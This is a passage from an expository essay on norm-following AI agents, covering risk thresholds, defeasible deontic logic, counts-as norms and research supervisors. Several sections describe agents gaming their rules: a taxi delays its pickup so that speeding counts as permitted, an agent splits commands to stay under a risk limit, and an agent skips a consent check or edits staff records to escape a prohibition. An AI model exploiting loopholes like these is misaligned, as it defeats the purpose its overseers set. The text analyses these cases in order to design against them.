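An agent could follow this rule by breaking every command into the parts it could carry out separately and checking each part against the limit. It would then gain nothing by issuing the parts as separate commands. But if the hospital's system can only open the two files together, opening them is a single choice with a risk of 11.6%, which is forbidden. Whether the agent may open both files therefore depends on whether it also has a command for opening just one. Tarsney calls the corresponding result for the skiers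 "extremely counterintuitive" but finds the alternatives worse.

He also tries to explain where the limit should come from, since it seems arbitrary to allow a 27% risk and forbid a 28% one. His example is a man with a ticket for a game who may have promised to help a friend paint her house at the same time. From worst to best, the outcomes are:

1. He goes to the game and breaks a promise.
2. He paints, although he had made no promise.
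3. He goes to the game, having made no promise.
4. He paints and keeps a promise.

Tarsney relies on stochastic dominance, the principle that one should reject an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of the ranking and more likely to reach at least one. If the chance of a promise is 50%, painting is certain to reach at least level 2, while the game has only a 50% chance of doing so. Both have a 50% chance of reaching at least level 3, and only painting can reach level 4, so the agent should paint. If the chance of a promise is 49%, the game has a 51% chance of reaching at least level 3, compared with 49% for painting, so the principle no longer rules out the game.

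The method appeals to designers because it needs only a ranking, not a penalty. But a limit of 50% would let Pac-Man go north or east. Tarsney agrees that a judge should not accept a 49% risk of punishing an innocent person, and he treats the result as a minimum that stricter principles could add to. The limit can also fall if the benefits are uncertain. In Tarsney's example, it drops to 40% if the man's team may lose and spoil his afternoon.

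#### Changing how the agent weighs

The argument doesn't apply to weighing, because expected penalties add up. If a file is worth 10 points and a violation carries a penalty of 100, each file might bring in 10 points with an expected penalty of 6, and both together would bring in 20 with an expected penalty of 12. The agent therefore gets the same advice whether it considers the files separately or together. Lee-Stronach offers two versions of weighing that still never allow an agent to commit a violation it is certain of for the sake of a benefit when it has a compliant alternative.

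The first rule compares actions by their expected wrongness and considers benefits only to break a tie. The agent can therefore always choose an action. Faced with a 20% risk and a 90% risk, it takes the 20% risk, whereas a 10% threshold would forbid both. But even the smallest difference in risk outweighs any benefit, as it did for the Pac-Man that never left its starting cell.

The second puts a ceiling on how much benefits can count. If a violation subtracts 100 points and benefits can never add up to more than 80, no benefit justifies an action that has more than an 80% chance of being a violation. Smaller risks may still be worth taking. A program can do this if it applies the ceiling to its whole plan. If it applied a new ceiling to each action, the agent could again get a forbidden plan approved by splitting it up.

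#### Forbidding only what the agent intends

A rule that forbids only intentional violations may still depend on probabilities, even if an agent knows what it intends. A planner could apply such a rule by rejecting a plan only if its success depends on the forbidden act. Huemer considers a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender. The pilot could say that he did not intend to kill innocent people, because his plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a soldier. To condemn him, the rule must cover people he has good reason to believe are innocent, which again raises the question of how probable their innocence must be. An agent that chooses by Q-values may also have no explicit plan to check.

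### Looking before acting

Pac-Man cannot look up the ghost's next move because it has not happened yet. A patient, by contrast, has already consented or refused, and the hospital may have a record of it. A probability of 6% can describe the uncertainty in either case, but checking existing facts can resolve it only in the patient's case.

*Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a 1991 case by Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. She would give the cure if she could identify it. Since she can't, the sensible choice is drug A, even though she knows it is not the best drug. If a quick test could distinguish B from C, she should run it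 first.

A rule-based agent must likewise decide on the facts it has, while an inspector can later judge the same action on facts the agent lacked. Its norms also determine what happens when a fact is missing. Suppose they are:

```
r1:    open_X, refused →C violate_privacy
r2:    ⇒C ¬violate_privacy
```

If the agent knows nothing about consent, it cannot prove "refused", so r1 does not apply. By r2, opening the file is then no violation, and the violation check allows it. The designer can reverse the burden of proof:

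```
r2:    ⇒C ¬violate_privacy
r3:    open_X ⇒C violate_privacy
r4:    open_X, consented ⇒C ¬violate_privacy
r3 > r2,  r4 > r3
```

Now opening the file counts as a violation unless the agent can prove consent. Tarsney mentions a similar proposal by Isaacs, that a risky act is permissible only if the agent knows it is not of the forbidden kind. Such a rule suits facts that the agent can check, but it would be the same as the cautious rule if applied to the ghost's next move.

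If a rule permits any action whose risk is below a threshold, the agent may have no reason to check. With a 6% risk and a 10% limit, it may open every file without looking at the consent register, and it earns 10 points per file. If it looks first, it has to leave 6% of the files closed and averages only 9.4 points, so a learning agent would discover that it does better by not looking. An agent that weighs the risk against the reward does have a reason to check. With a penalty of 100 points, opening a file without looking is worth 4 points on average, so checking an accurate register is worth up to 5.4 points.

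A designer who uses a threshold should therefore also require the agent to check when it can do so with reasonable effort, and apply the threshold only to the risk that remains. The check must itself be permitted, so the agent may not open a confidential file to find out whether the patient has consented to opening it. Even if the register is wrong for 5% of the patients who consented and 5% of those who refused, an entry that records consent lowers the risk from 6% to about 0.3%.

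Even when the missing fact lies in the future, the agent can sometimes wait for it. With the ghost at (3,4), Pac-Man may stop for one turn, losing one point, and see where the ghost goes. Going north will still be forbidden on the next turn only if the ghost moves to (2,4). From the other three cells it could move to, the ghost cannot reach (2,4) in one move, so Pac-Man can collect the pellet without risk of eating the ghost.

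## When what an action counts as depends on context

An agent can know every physical detail of an action and still not know what it counts as. This differs from Pac-Man's uncertainty about where the ghost went, which he could resolve by waiting a turn. In the shoplifting example, the manager can push a trolley of unpaid goods out of the door without stealing, but a customer who does the same is stealing. "Leaving with unpaid goods counts as stealing" is therefore false unless qualified, as is nearly every other counts-as norm.

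What an action counts as may depend on the person or on the institution. For example, presenting a staff card counts as paying in a hospital's canteen, which takes the price out of the employee's wages, but not in the bookshop across the street.

The words "in context C" in Searle's formula allow such qualifications. Alcaraz writes C(A, B | Y) for "in context Y, A counts as B". An unqualified norm is the special case in which Y is always true.

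### Keeping the context with the prohibition

As with the raised hand at the auction, a derived prohibition holds only in the context of its counts-as norm:

1. Leaving with unpaid goods counts as stealing if the person is not the manager.
2. Stealing is forbidden.
3. So leaving with unpaid goods is forbidden if the person is not the manager.

If a program stores line 3 without its last clause, it will stop the manager from taking spoiled food out to the bins. Storing a permission without its context can do more harm. Suppose a robot that fetches lunches works out that it may leave the canteen after presenting a staff card, and stores this as "after presenting the card, leaving is allowed". If it is then sent to the bookshop, it will present the card and leave with a book it hasn't paid for.

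Designers can store such results to avoid running the theorem prover at every step, as Neufeld does in the normative filter. This is safe only if the stored entries distinguish every fact that the contexts mention. If the designer leaves out the person's role, customers and managers share one entry, and whichever the program tests first determines the result for both. Learned behaviour has the same weakness. Pac-Man could not use its permission to eat blue ghosts because its features did not include colour.

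When an agent chains counts-as norms, the derived norm applies only where all their contexts hold. If leaving with unpaid goods counts as stealing for everyone except the manager, and stealing counts as gross misconduct for employees, then leaving with unpaid goods counts as gross misconduct for employees other than the manager. The contexts must also hold when the agent acts. A manager who loses the job at noon can no longer rely on what the program derived that morning.

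### Three ways to write the context down

The simplest way is to add the context to the conditions of the rule:

```
leave_unpaid, not_manager →C steal
```

Anyone can tell from this rule when it applies. But the agent has to establish "not_manager" before it can derive a theft, so an agent without a staff list will never identify a theft. The rule also needs exceptions for customers who take free samples and police officers who remove goods as evidence. Each exception adds a condition, and the designer can never be sure that the list of exceptions is complete. Researchers in artificial intelligence call this the qualification problem.

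In their larger Pac-Man games, Neufeld and colleagues put contexts into the conditions of the regulative norms and used no counts-as norms. A separate labelling function supplies the facts that hold in each state, and they suggest that a program that recognises objects in images could do this. If such a program labelled events in a shop as "theft", it would have to handle the exception involving the manager, and an inspector would not find that exception in the norms.

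The second way is to make the counts-as norm defeasible and write the exceptions as separate rules:

```
r1:    leave_unpaid ⇒C steal
r2:    leave_unpaid, manager ⇒C ¬steal
r2 > r1
```

Now leaving with unpaid goods counts as stealing unless the agent can prove that the person is the manager. The designer can later add an exception for free samples without changing r1, and can add exceptions to exceptions, such as a ban on the manager removing stock during an audit. But the designer has to place every new rule in the ranking, because if two rules conflict and neither outranks the other, the agent can't conclude either that the act is stealing or that it isn't.

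The third way is to attach each counts-as norm to a role or an institution. In Herzig and colleagues' logic, which uses roles, a priest's gestures at a wedding count as marrying the couple because he plays the role of priest, and the same gestures made by a guest would not. Agents can take on and lose roles, but only through actions that count as doing so, because holding a role is itself an institutional fact. An employee can become the manager by changing a physical fact only if some norm makes that change count as an appointment.

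The logic assumes a single institution, so the canteen and the bookshop would need separate categories, such as "paid in the canteen" and "paid in the bookshop". It also rules out norms under which the same action makes an institutional fact true in one role and false in another. So the designer can attach the theft norm to the role of customer, but can't give the manager's role a norm that cancels it. If the manager also shops there on days off, something else has to determine which role applies.

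Separate sets of norms suit an agent that moves between institutions, since it can switch from the canteen's norms to the bookshop's when it enters the bookshop. They work less well where institutions overlap, for example if an outside caterer runs the canteen and has its own rules about payment. A designer can combine the methods by selecting a set of norms according to the institution and using defeasible rules to handle exceptions within that set.

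#### A supervisor that takes account of context

Alcaraz built a supervisor called π-NoCCHIO, after Pinocchio, that works out exceptions from the views of several interested parties. Each party, such as a taxi company or the police, has a model called an avatar. The avatar contains counts-as norms that turn facts into arguments, and a list of which arguments defeat which. In one example, a self-driving taxi on duty has stopped on a city road, and there is a nearly empty car park within 40 metres. The supervisor considers the norm against stopping on the road:

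1. The taxi is on a road, so the norm applies.
2. The company's avatar supplies the argument that the vehicle is a taxi, which defeats the norm.
3. The police avatar supplies the argument that there is parking nearby, which defeats the argument about taxis.
4. Nothing defeats the argument about parking, so the norm is back in force and the taxi has violated it.

If the car park had been full, the argument about taxis would have stood and the stop would not have been a violation.

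The taxi learns from these verdicts the same way as the norm-guided Pac-Man. In Alcaraz's illustration, stopping at once for a customer is worth 100 points but involves a violation. Driving on to the car park is worth 80 points at 70 km/h, 60 at 50 km/h and 40 at 30 km/h, but 70 km/h breaks the speed limit. The taxi therefore drives on at 50 km/h, the highest-scoring option without a violation.

After training, the designer can remove the avatars, which keeps the parties' reasoning private. The taxi then has only its learned values, so it must be able to observe every fact that an exception depends on. In a test on a 10-by-10 grid, the taxi could read the clock only in blocks of five steps. It scored 77 of a possible 79 points because it couldn't tell when its off-duty morning was about to end.

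### When the list of counts-as norms runs out

All three methods assume that someone has already classified the action. In a 1958 essay, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He thought general words have a core of settled cases surrounded by doubtful ones, and that rule-makers can't remove the doubt by drafting more carefully, because they can't foresee every case. He later called this the open texture of law, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

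An agent might have these norms for the park:

```
r1:    car →C vehicle
r2:    motorcycle →C vehicle
r3:    ⇒C ¬vehicle
```

Suppose the agent has to deliver a parcel by electric scooter. Neither r1 nor r2 applies, so by r3 the scooter is not a vehicle, and the agent rides it through the park at full speed. The council may well have meant to forbid this, but it wrote the list before the scooter came on the market.

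#### Permission or prohibition by default

Rule r3 makes permission the default. Alcaraz's supervisor does something similar when the arguments about a norm are evenly matched. It first checks whether one party ranks above the others, and if that doesn't settle the matter, it treats the norm as not in force and reports no violation. This default means the agent can always act, but it also permits the act that somebody wanted to forbid wherever the norms have a gap.

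With the opposite default, anything not listed as harmless counts as a vehicle. The agent now keeps the scooter out, but it also keeps out prams, wheelchairs and shopping bags until somebody lists them. The list of harmless things is incomplete, just as the list of vehicles was, but the mistakes are now refusals, which people are more likely to notice and report. A narrower default, such as counting anything with a motor as a vehicle unless a norm excludes it, leads to fewer of these mistakes. It keeps out the scooter and allows prams, but it still keeps out electric wheelchairs.

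#### Comparing new cases with settled ones

An agent can also reason by analogy. Suppose the council considers motors, speed and weight, and has ruled that mopeds are vehicles and prams are not. The agent can then classify a new object as a vehicle if it equals or exceeds the moped in all three respects, and as not a vehicle if it doesn't exceed the pram in any of them. The figures in the table are illustrative.

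| Object | Motor | Top speed | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moped | Yes | 45 km/h | 90 kg | Vehicle (settled) |
| Pram | No | 6 km/h | 15 kg | Not a vehicle (settled) |
| Quad bike | Yes | 80 km/h | 250 kg | Vehicle |
| Doll's pram | No | 5 km/h | 3 kg | Not a vehicle |
| Electric scooter | Yes | 25 km/h | 14 kg | Undecided |
| Bicycle | No | 30 km/h | 13 kg | Undecided |

The method extends the list without guesswork, but it leaves the scooter undecided. A scooter has a motor but is slower and lighter than a moped. Each new ruling would leave fewer cases undecided. If the council banned scooters, anything with a motor that was at least as fast and heavy as a scooter would be a vehicle too.

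The results also depend on choosing the right features. Lon Fuller replied to Hart in 1958 with the case of a military truck, in perfect working order, that local people want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck exceeds the moped in every respect, so the agent would keep it out. Fuller argued that one can't apply even the word "vehicle" without asking what the rule is for. An agent could take that purpose into account only if someone told it that the rule is meant to prevent noise and accidents, and it could predict that a truck on a pedestal will cause neither.

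#### Asking

The agent can ask for a ruling only if it recognises that it needs one. With r3, it never does, because it can always prove that an unlisted object is not a vehicle. Without r3, it can prove neither "vehicle" nor "not vehicle" for the scooter, which can prompt it to ask. Until it gets a ruling, it should usually stay out of the park, unless waiting would break some other obligation.

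Alcaraz's supervisor lets a human operator switch a norm on or off for the agent's next step, overriding the avatars. The agent's observations include this setting, and during training the program changes it at random so that the agent learns to respond. In one test, the supervisor enforced the speed limit with a probability of 10% even when an exception applied, and the taxi learned to comply. Operators still have to notice that something is wrong, because the taxi does not prompt them for a decision. Alcaraz also warns that an intruder could use the switch to turn norms off, and suggests excluding the most sensitive norms from it.

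The agent should store the answer with its context, as it would any other counts-as norm. If a warden lets it ride through an empty park at six in the morning, it shouldn't assume that it may also ride there on a Sunday afternoon.

### Changing the context

An agent can often change the context in which it acts. If A counts as B in context C, and B is forbidden, the agent must not do A while C holds. As with the two parts of shoplifting, it can comply by avoiding either A or C. A customer with a full trolley can avoid stealing by paying before leaving, which is what the shop wants. A software agent with access to the staff records could get the same result by listing the customer as the manager. In both cases, leaving doesn't count as stealing, and the norm by itself doesn't distinguish between the two.

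The restraining bolts were also vulnerable to norm avoidance, which *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) describes as following the formal rules while exploiting a loophole to get round their purpose. Alcaraz's dissertation compares this with people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners were allowed out for walks.

His taxi found a loophole of this kind on its own. In one version of the grid, the taxi loses one point for each step with a passenger on board, or half a point if it drives fast. It loses nothing when it has no passenger. Speeding is forbidden unless the taxi is late, and being out in the evening with a passenger counts as being late. The taxi learned to wait until evening before picking up its passenger, so that it counted as late from the start and could drive fast all the way. This saved it at most 4.5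 points out of about 140.

Alcaraz doubts that defining lateness more carefully would be enough, because conceptual mistakes in software have often gone unnoticed. He also thinks that designers can fairly hold artificial agents to a stricter standard than people. A law against adopting dogs during a lockdown would be unfair to people who really wanted one, and people have a right to adopt a dog even for the sake of the walks, but an artificial agent has no such right.

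#### Alcaraz's definition

The formal definition of 2026 distinguishes two ways of doing what a norm forbids. An action is non-compliant if the norm forbids it, whether or not an exception applies, and it is a violation only if none does. When an exception applies, the norm is "defeated". Norm avoidance is non-compliance with a defeated norm when the agent lacks a good excuse. There are two excuses:

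- Something other than the agent defeated the norm, and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal.
- The agent defeated the norm while pursuing one of its goals in a fully compliant way, and it had no compliant way to reach that goal that would have left the norm in force.

As worded, the definition requires the agent to have both excuses. A car that drives on the pavement because an obstacle has completely blocked the street would then be at fault, although Alcaraz regards this as correct behaviour. His test cases make sense only if one excuse is enough.

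A learning agent also needs a test of responsibility to apply the definition. Under Alcaraz's test, the agent is responsible for defeating a norm if it could have chosen another action that would have made the defeat less likely.

#### Three remedies and six tests

The remedies extend the method of ranking Q-values. An agent using the first, Lex, chooses actions that minimise violations, then minimise non-compliance with norms that it defeated itself, and then maximise its reward. Lex-C adds two steps before the last: reaching as many goals as possible, and complying even with norms that something else defeated. Lex-O works like Lex-C but excuses an agent that defeated a norm while taking the best route to another of its goals, provided it could reach that goal without non-compliance.

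Alcaraz tested them in six small worlds in which the outcome of every action is certain. "Yes" in the table means that the agent behaved as he thinks it should.

| Situation | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the street and there is no detour, so a car may use the pavement | Use the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but with a longer detour | Take the detour | No | No | Yes | Yes |
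| An agent may buy energy from the national grid only if it has used less than the best amount from a shared pool | Use the best amount and buy none | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but the agent can use less in order to share energy with its neighbours | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
| A tram may speed if it is late, and can make itself late by waiting for more passengers | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
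| The same, but at a busy stop where serving more passengers is a goal in itself | Wait, keep to the limit and shorten the next stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lex fails when there is a detour because the car did not cause the obstruction. Driving on the pavement therefore doesn't count against the car in either of the first two steps, and the shorter route brings more reward. Lex-C fails in the neighbours case because the agent itself lifted the restriction by sharing, so buying energy afterwards counts against it. Alcaraz concedes that one could disagree about this case. Anyone who thinks the agent should not buy energy after sharing can use Lex-C, which then gets all six cases right.

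The tests show that the remedies work as he intended in simple cases, but he chose both the cases and the right answers. Lex-C and Lex-O also require the designer to mark which states achieve a goal. The excuse in Lex-O is broader than the one in the definition, because it applies even if the agent could have reached the other goal without defeating the norm. So an agent with two equally good ways of helping its neighbours could choose the one that also lets it buy energy.

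Whether the definition of norm avoidance applies depends on where the designer writes the exception. Suppose the shop forbids leaving with unpaid goods but makes an exception for the manager. An agent that has itself listed as the manager and then leaves with the goods fails to comply with a norm that it defeated, which is norm avoidance. Now suppose the shop forbids stealing, and leaving with unpaid goods counts as stealing unless the person is the manager. An agent that does the same things hasn't stolen anything according to the norms, so it complies with a prohibition that nothing has defeated. The definition doesn't cover this case, and neither Lex nor its variants would count anything against the agent.

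A designer who uses contextual counts-as norms therefore also needs norms about changing the context. For example, a norm could forbid the agent to edit the staff records or do anything else that counts as appointing a manager. But a general ban on changing the context would also stop customers from paying, so the designer has to specify which changes are legitimate.

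## Permissions and exceptions stated at different levels

An exception may describe an act at a lower level than the prohibition it belongs to. Neufeld gives an example from traffic law:

- A driver must not proceed at a red light.
- A driver may turn right at a red light if it is safe to do so.

Human drivers understand the permission as an exception because they know that turning right is a way of proceeding. A program needs a counts-as norm that says so. Without one, it can't prove that turning right is forbidden, so there is no prohibition for the permission to override. A self-driving car with only these two rules could turn right at any red light, even in front of a lorry, and the words "if it is safe" would make no difference.

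Once the designer adds the rule that turning right counts as proceeding, there is a prohibition for the permission to override. Whether the permission works as intended depends on whether the agent uses transfer rules or the violation check.

### Computing the right turn both ways

Suppose the light is red and the turn is safe. With transfer rules, the theory is:

```
facts: red, safe
r1:    red ⇒O ¬proceed
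r2:    O(¬proceed) ⇒O ¬right
r3:    O(¬proceed) ⇒O ¬straight
r4:    safe ⇝O right
```

Rule r1 makes it obligatory not to proceed, so r2 and r3 both apply. The permission, r4, is a defeater that opposes r2, and no rule outranks r4, so the prohibition on turning right cannot be proved. Nothing opposes r3, so the car still may not go straight. If the turn were unsafe, r4 would not apply and turning right would be forbidden too. This is the desired result. Neufeld says in the dissertation that an ordinary permission is enough for this procedure.

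The violation check instead adds the turn to the facts and derives what it counts as:

```
facts: red, safe, right
r1:    red ⇒O ¬proceed
r4:    safe ⇝O right
r5:    right →C proceed
r6:    ⇒C ¬proceed
```

Rule r5 implies that the car proceeds, and r1 obliges it not to. The check therefore reports a violation, although the traffic rules allow the turn. The permission has no effect because it opposes only a prohibition on turning right, which this theory never derives.

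#### Neufeld's repair

The dissertation recognises the problem and changes the theory in two places. The supervisor no longer adds the action as a fact, which nothing could defeat, but as the conclusion of a defeasible rule. The permission then becomes a defeater against that conclusion:

```
r7:    ⇒C right
r8:    safe ⇝C ¬right
```

Rule r8 blocks r7, so the theory no longer proves that the car turns right. Rule r5 then has no effect, r6 yields "the car does not proceed", and the check finds no violation. (Neufeld's version of the red-light example leaves out the default r6. Without it, even stopping at the light would count as a violation.)

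Neufeld tested this repair on the merchant that must avoid deforestation but may pick up wood if it is carrying none. A further norm permits it to cut down a tree whenever it may pick up wood, so the second permission depends on the first. A defeater alone cannot express this dependence because it never proves a conclusion. The supervisor therefore derives each permission as a separate conclusion, which then triggers the defeater. In the test game, the merchant took one piece of wood and left all the other trees standing.

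The repair works here because no other norm depends on whether the merchant cuts wood, but it is unsound in general. To excuse the car for proceeding, it treats the car as if it were not turning, which also hides everything else the turn counts as. Suppose the street on the right is one-way and has a no-entry sign. Turning right then counts as driving the wrong way, but the check misses this violation because the theory can't prove that the car turns right. Also, if turning right counts as following a police diversion, the check will wrongly report that a car turning right has failed to follow the diversion.

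Transfer rules have a similar weakness. A defeater opposes every rule with the contrary conclusion, so r4 blocks any prohibition on turning right, even one that comes from the no-entry sign.

#### Lifting only the intended prohibition

For the violation check, a sound repair is to write the permission at the level of the prohibition and keep the low-level action as a condition:

```
r9:    safe, right ⇝O proceed
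```

The check adds the action back to the facts. When it tests a safe right turn, r9 lifts the prohibition on proceeding, but the theory still proves that the car turns right, so it still detects the wrong-way driving. If r9 left out "right", it would also let the car go straight through the red light.

This repair assumes the agent does one thing at a time. If an emergency permits a hospital's agent to open file X, a rule of this form would also exempt a single command that opens both X and another confidential file. To prevent this, the check would have to test each file separately.

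With transfer rules, the designer can add an act between turning right and proceeding, here called turning right on red:

```
r10:   O(¬proceed) ⇒O ¬right_on_red
r11:   red, O(¬right_on_red) ⇒O ¬right
r12:   safe ⇝O right_on_red
r13:   no_entry, O(¬wrong_way) ⇒O ¬right
```

Rules r10 and r11 replace r2, and r12 replaces r4. The permission now interrupts the chain from the red light to the prohibition on turning right, but does not affect r13. Neufeld's vegetarian Pac-Man can have the same structure, for example by keeping the general prohibition on eating ghosts and adding a permission to eat the orange one. Pac-Man still may not go north if the blue ghost is there too, because the permission applies to eating the orange ghost, not to going north.

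The table compares the results at a red light when the turn is safe.

| Procedure | What the permission applies to | Right turn | Straight on | Right turn past a no-entry sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer rules | Turning right | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed, wrongly |
| Transfer rules | Turning right on red | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Violation check | Turning right | Violation, wrongly | Violation | Violation |
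| Violation check | Turning right, with Neufeld's repair | No violation | Violation | No violation, wrongly |
| Violation check | Proceeding, if the car turns right | No violation | Violation | Violation |

### A permitted act with a forbidden way of doing it

Suppose the light is green, so the driver may proceed, but a sign forbids right turns. Both procedures handle this without repair because the sign directly forbids turning right, and a permission to proceed opposes only a prohibition on proceeding.

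Permissions do not pass down to more specific acts as prohibitions do. A prohibition rules an act out of every acceptable world, but a permission to proceed means only that the car proceeds in at least one of them, where it may be going straight on. If permissions did pass down, the driver could argue that permission to proceed includes permission to turn right, and the result would be different.

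Permission for a specific act implies permission for the more general act. If turning right implies proceeding, then any acceptable world that contains a right turn also contains an instance of proceeding, so proceeding is permitted too. In standard deontic logic, whenever a right turn on red is safe, the rule that permits it therefore contradicts the rule that forbids proceeding on red. Defeasible deontic logic avoids the contradiction by treating the permission as a defeater, which can block the prohibition on turning right but doesn't prove a permission that would extend to proceeding.

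People often treat a permission as covering the ordinary ways of using it. A guest who may use the kitchen doesn't ask again before boiling a kettle. If everything is permitted unless a rule forbids it, the agent needs no extra principle to conclude that the guest may boil the kettle, because no rule forbids it. But if everything is forbidden unless a rule permits it, a high-level permission is useless unless it also covers the low-level actions that carry it out.

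### Instructions that change over time

In the theories so far, a defeater wins unless the designer ranks another rule above it. In *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) try to resolve conflicts automatically, using only how the acts are related and when each norm was stated. In their example, a sister said "Do not help me cook" weeks ago and now says "Help me cook these vegetables."

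The calculus uses inheritance, so the sister's obligations also apply to more general acts and her prohibitions to more specific ones. If she calls an act optional, more general acts are not forbidden and more specific acts are not obligatory. She overrides any of these inferences if she later contradicts it. A later statement can make an exception to a prohibition if it concerns the same act or a more specific one, and it overrides an obligation if it concerns the same act or a more general one. The table gives the main results that Olson and colleagues prove. In their versions, one statement concerns Mondays and the other mornings, so the results apply to Monday mornings.

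| The sister's two statements | In this order | In the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| You cannot help cook. You must help cook. | You must help | You must not help |
| You cannot cook. Helping cook is optional. | You may help, but other cooking stays forbidden | You must not help |
| You cannot cook vegetables. You must help cook vegetables. | You must help cook them | You must not help cook them |
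| Cooking is optional. You must help cook. | You must help | You need not help |
| You must cook. Helping cook is optional. | You need not help | The same |
| You must cook. You cannot cook vegetables. | You must not cook vegetables | The same |
| Cooking is optional. You cannot cook vegetables. | You must not cook vegetables | The same |
| You must cook vegetables. Helping cook is optional. | You need not help cook vegetables | The same |
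| Helping cook is optional. You cannot cook vegetables. | You must not help cook vegetables | The same |

In the first four rows, the inferences from the two statements conflict, and the later statement takes precedence. In the other rows, the inferences don't conflict, so the order of the statements makes no difference. For example, the obligation to cook doesn't imply an obligation to cook vegetables, because the helper can cook something else.

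Lawyers and programmers often use a separate rule that the more specific norm wins. Olson and colleagues call this rule a "red herring". They say the more specific norm wins regardless of order only when the two norms do not really conflict.

#### Objections to recency and specificity

If later norms override earlier ones, a new norm can cancel exceptions that nobody meant to cancel. Suppose a legislature permits right turns on red one year and re-enacts the general ban on proceeding at red lights the next. The calculus would forbid right turns again. Lawyers avoid this with the maxim that a later general law does not repeal an earlier special one. Olson and colleagues can answer that they are modelling one person's changing wishes, where the order of her statements matters. They contrast this with John Horty's work, which is closer to legal theory and treats norms as an unordered set. Their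 answer is reasonable for a sister in her kitchen, though she too may have forgotten an exception she made weeks ago. For a traffic code, it is safer to let the designer rank the rules.

The claim about specificity has a problem when a norm is narrower in its context but not in the act it describes. Suppose the sister says "Do not help me cook on Monday mornings" and later "You must help me cook on Mondays". Both statements are about helping her cook, so the later one takes precedence and the agent must help on Monday morning. Many people would take the first statement as a standing exception. If the designer treats "helping cook on a Monday morning" as a narrower kind of act, the prohibition survives in either order. The result therefore depends on whether the designer puts the time into the context or into the act. A designer can avoid this by always writing such qualifications into the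 act, but then the result relies on specificity, which the calculus was supposed to make unnecessary.

"You must cook" and "you cannot cook vegetables" are compatible only if there is something else to cook. If the sister has only vegetables, the helper has to break one of the norms. The calculus returns both norms but does not determine which one to break, so the agent needs another method to decide, such as Neufeld's lesser-evil count.

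### Medical records and overlapping norms

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, adapt this approach to an assistant that decides whether it may share somebody's information. In their example, a woman called Karli gives the assistant instructions about her medical records. The assistant uses norms only to veto plans, not to form them, so it treats "you must share" only as permission to share. By default, it assumes that Karli forbids anything she has not permitted. Olson and colleagues consider this default suitable for private information but prefer the opposite for harmless acts such as walking.

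With this default, permissions have to pass down. If Karli says "You may share my medical records", the assistant concludes that it may tell a pharmacist about one of her prescriptions. The 2024 calculus does not allow this inference, and Olson and colleagues acknowledge that the inference would be unsound under the possible-worlds semantics behind the earlier rules. Passing permissions down does not bring back the problem that permitting anything permits everything, because the assistant passes down only permissions that Karli stated and never first widens a permission for p to one for "p or q".

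Four rules settle conflicts between permissions and prohibitions:

- **A later permission makes an exception to a prohibition that covers it.** After "Do not share my medical records", Karli says that the assistant may tell her husband what prescriptions she is taking. It may now tell him that and nothing else.
- **A later prohibition cancels a permission that it covers.** Karli says that the assistant must share her health conditions with her children, and later says "Do not share my medical records". It may no longer tell even the children.
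- **A narrower prohibition makes an exception to a broader permission, in either order.** If the assistant may share Karli's records but must not tell her husband about her prescriptions, it may share everything except those with him.
- **Where a permission and a prohibition only partly overlap, the prohibition wins in the overlap, in either order.** If the assistant may share her records but must not upset her husband, it may share them only when this does not upset him.

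Under the second rule, favouring recency puts people who depend on the information at risk. Karli may have been thinking of an insurance company when she said "Do not share my medical records", and one of her children may need to know about an inherited condition. One defence of the rule is that she can correct a mistaken silence by repeating the permission, but she can't take back a disclosure. The assistant could reduce the harm by asking whether the new instruction includes her children.

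Under the third rule, an old, narrow prohibition still holds after a new, broad permission. If Karli was once hiding a prescription from her husband and now says "You may share my medical records", she may well mean to include him. The same defence applies, and she can lift the prohibition by naming her husband and the prescriptions.

The first rule has the opposite risk, because a mistake leads to a disclosure. Karli may give permission without remembering why she imposed the prohibition. But if an earlier prohibition always overrode a later permission, she would have to withdraw the whole prohibition to make any exception. The permission also covers only the part she describes, which limits the possible damage.

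#### Why the prohibition wins in an overlap

In the 2024 calculus, the prohibition takes precedence where it overlaps with a permission, because only the prohibition passes down to more specific actions. "You cannot cook vegetables" also forbids helping cook vegetables, while "helping cook is optional" does not make every way of helping permissible. In the 2026 version, the permission passes down too, so the two norms conflict and the designers have to choose which takes precedence.

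A good reason to choose the prohibition is that, as Neufeld points out, nobody can violate a permission. A person who may enter a room is free to stay outside. An assistant that obeys the prohibition therefore complies with both norms. The rule also gives the right answer for the no-entry sign. Turning right on red overlaps with entering a one-way street the wrong way, so permission to do the first does not excuse the second. But the agent must compare the acts in general. If it included the fact that every right turn at this junction enters the one-way street, the turn would fall wholly under the prohibition, and a later permission to turn right would override the sign.

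This reason is weaker when the prohibition overlaps with an obligation. If Karli says that the assistant must tell her children about her illness, and telling them would upset her husband, the assistant breaks the obligation by staying silent. Under the 2026 rules it still stays silent, because the rules have reduced the obligation to a permission. Karli can change the result by saying that the assistant may tell them even if this upsets her husband, since that permission falls within the prohibition and comes later, but she may not have the chance in an emergency.

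In one example from the researchers' test data, a user called Plato likes juice and soda. He says "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates" and then "You may share my preferences about juice." When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the researchers count "I can't say" as the correct answer. The permission covers telling anyone about juice, so it only partly overlaps with the prohibition, and the prohibition takes precedence. Yet someone who says these two things in a row may well mean the second as an exception to the first. Plato can make that clear by naming Socrates in the permission.

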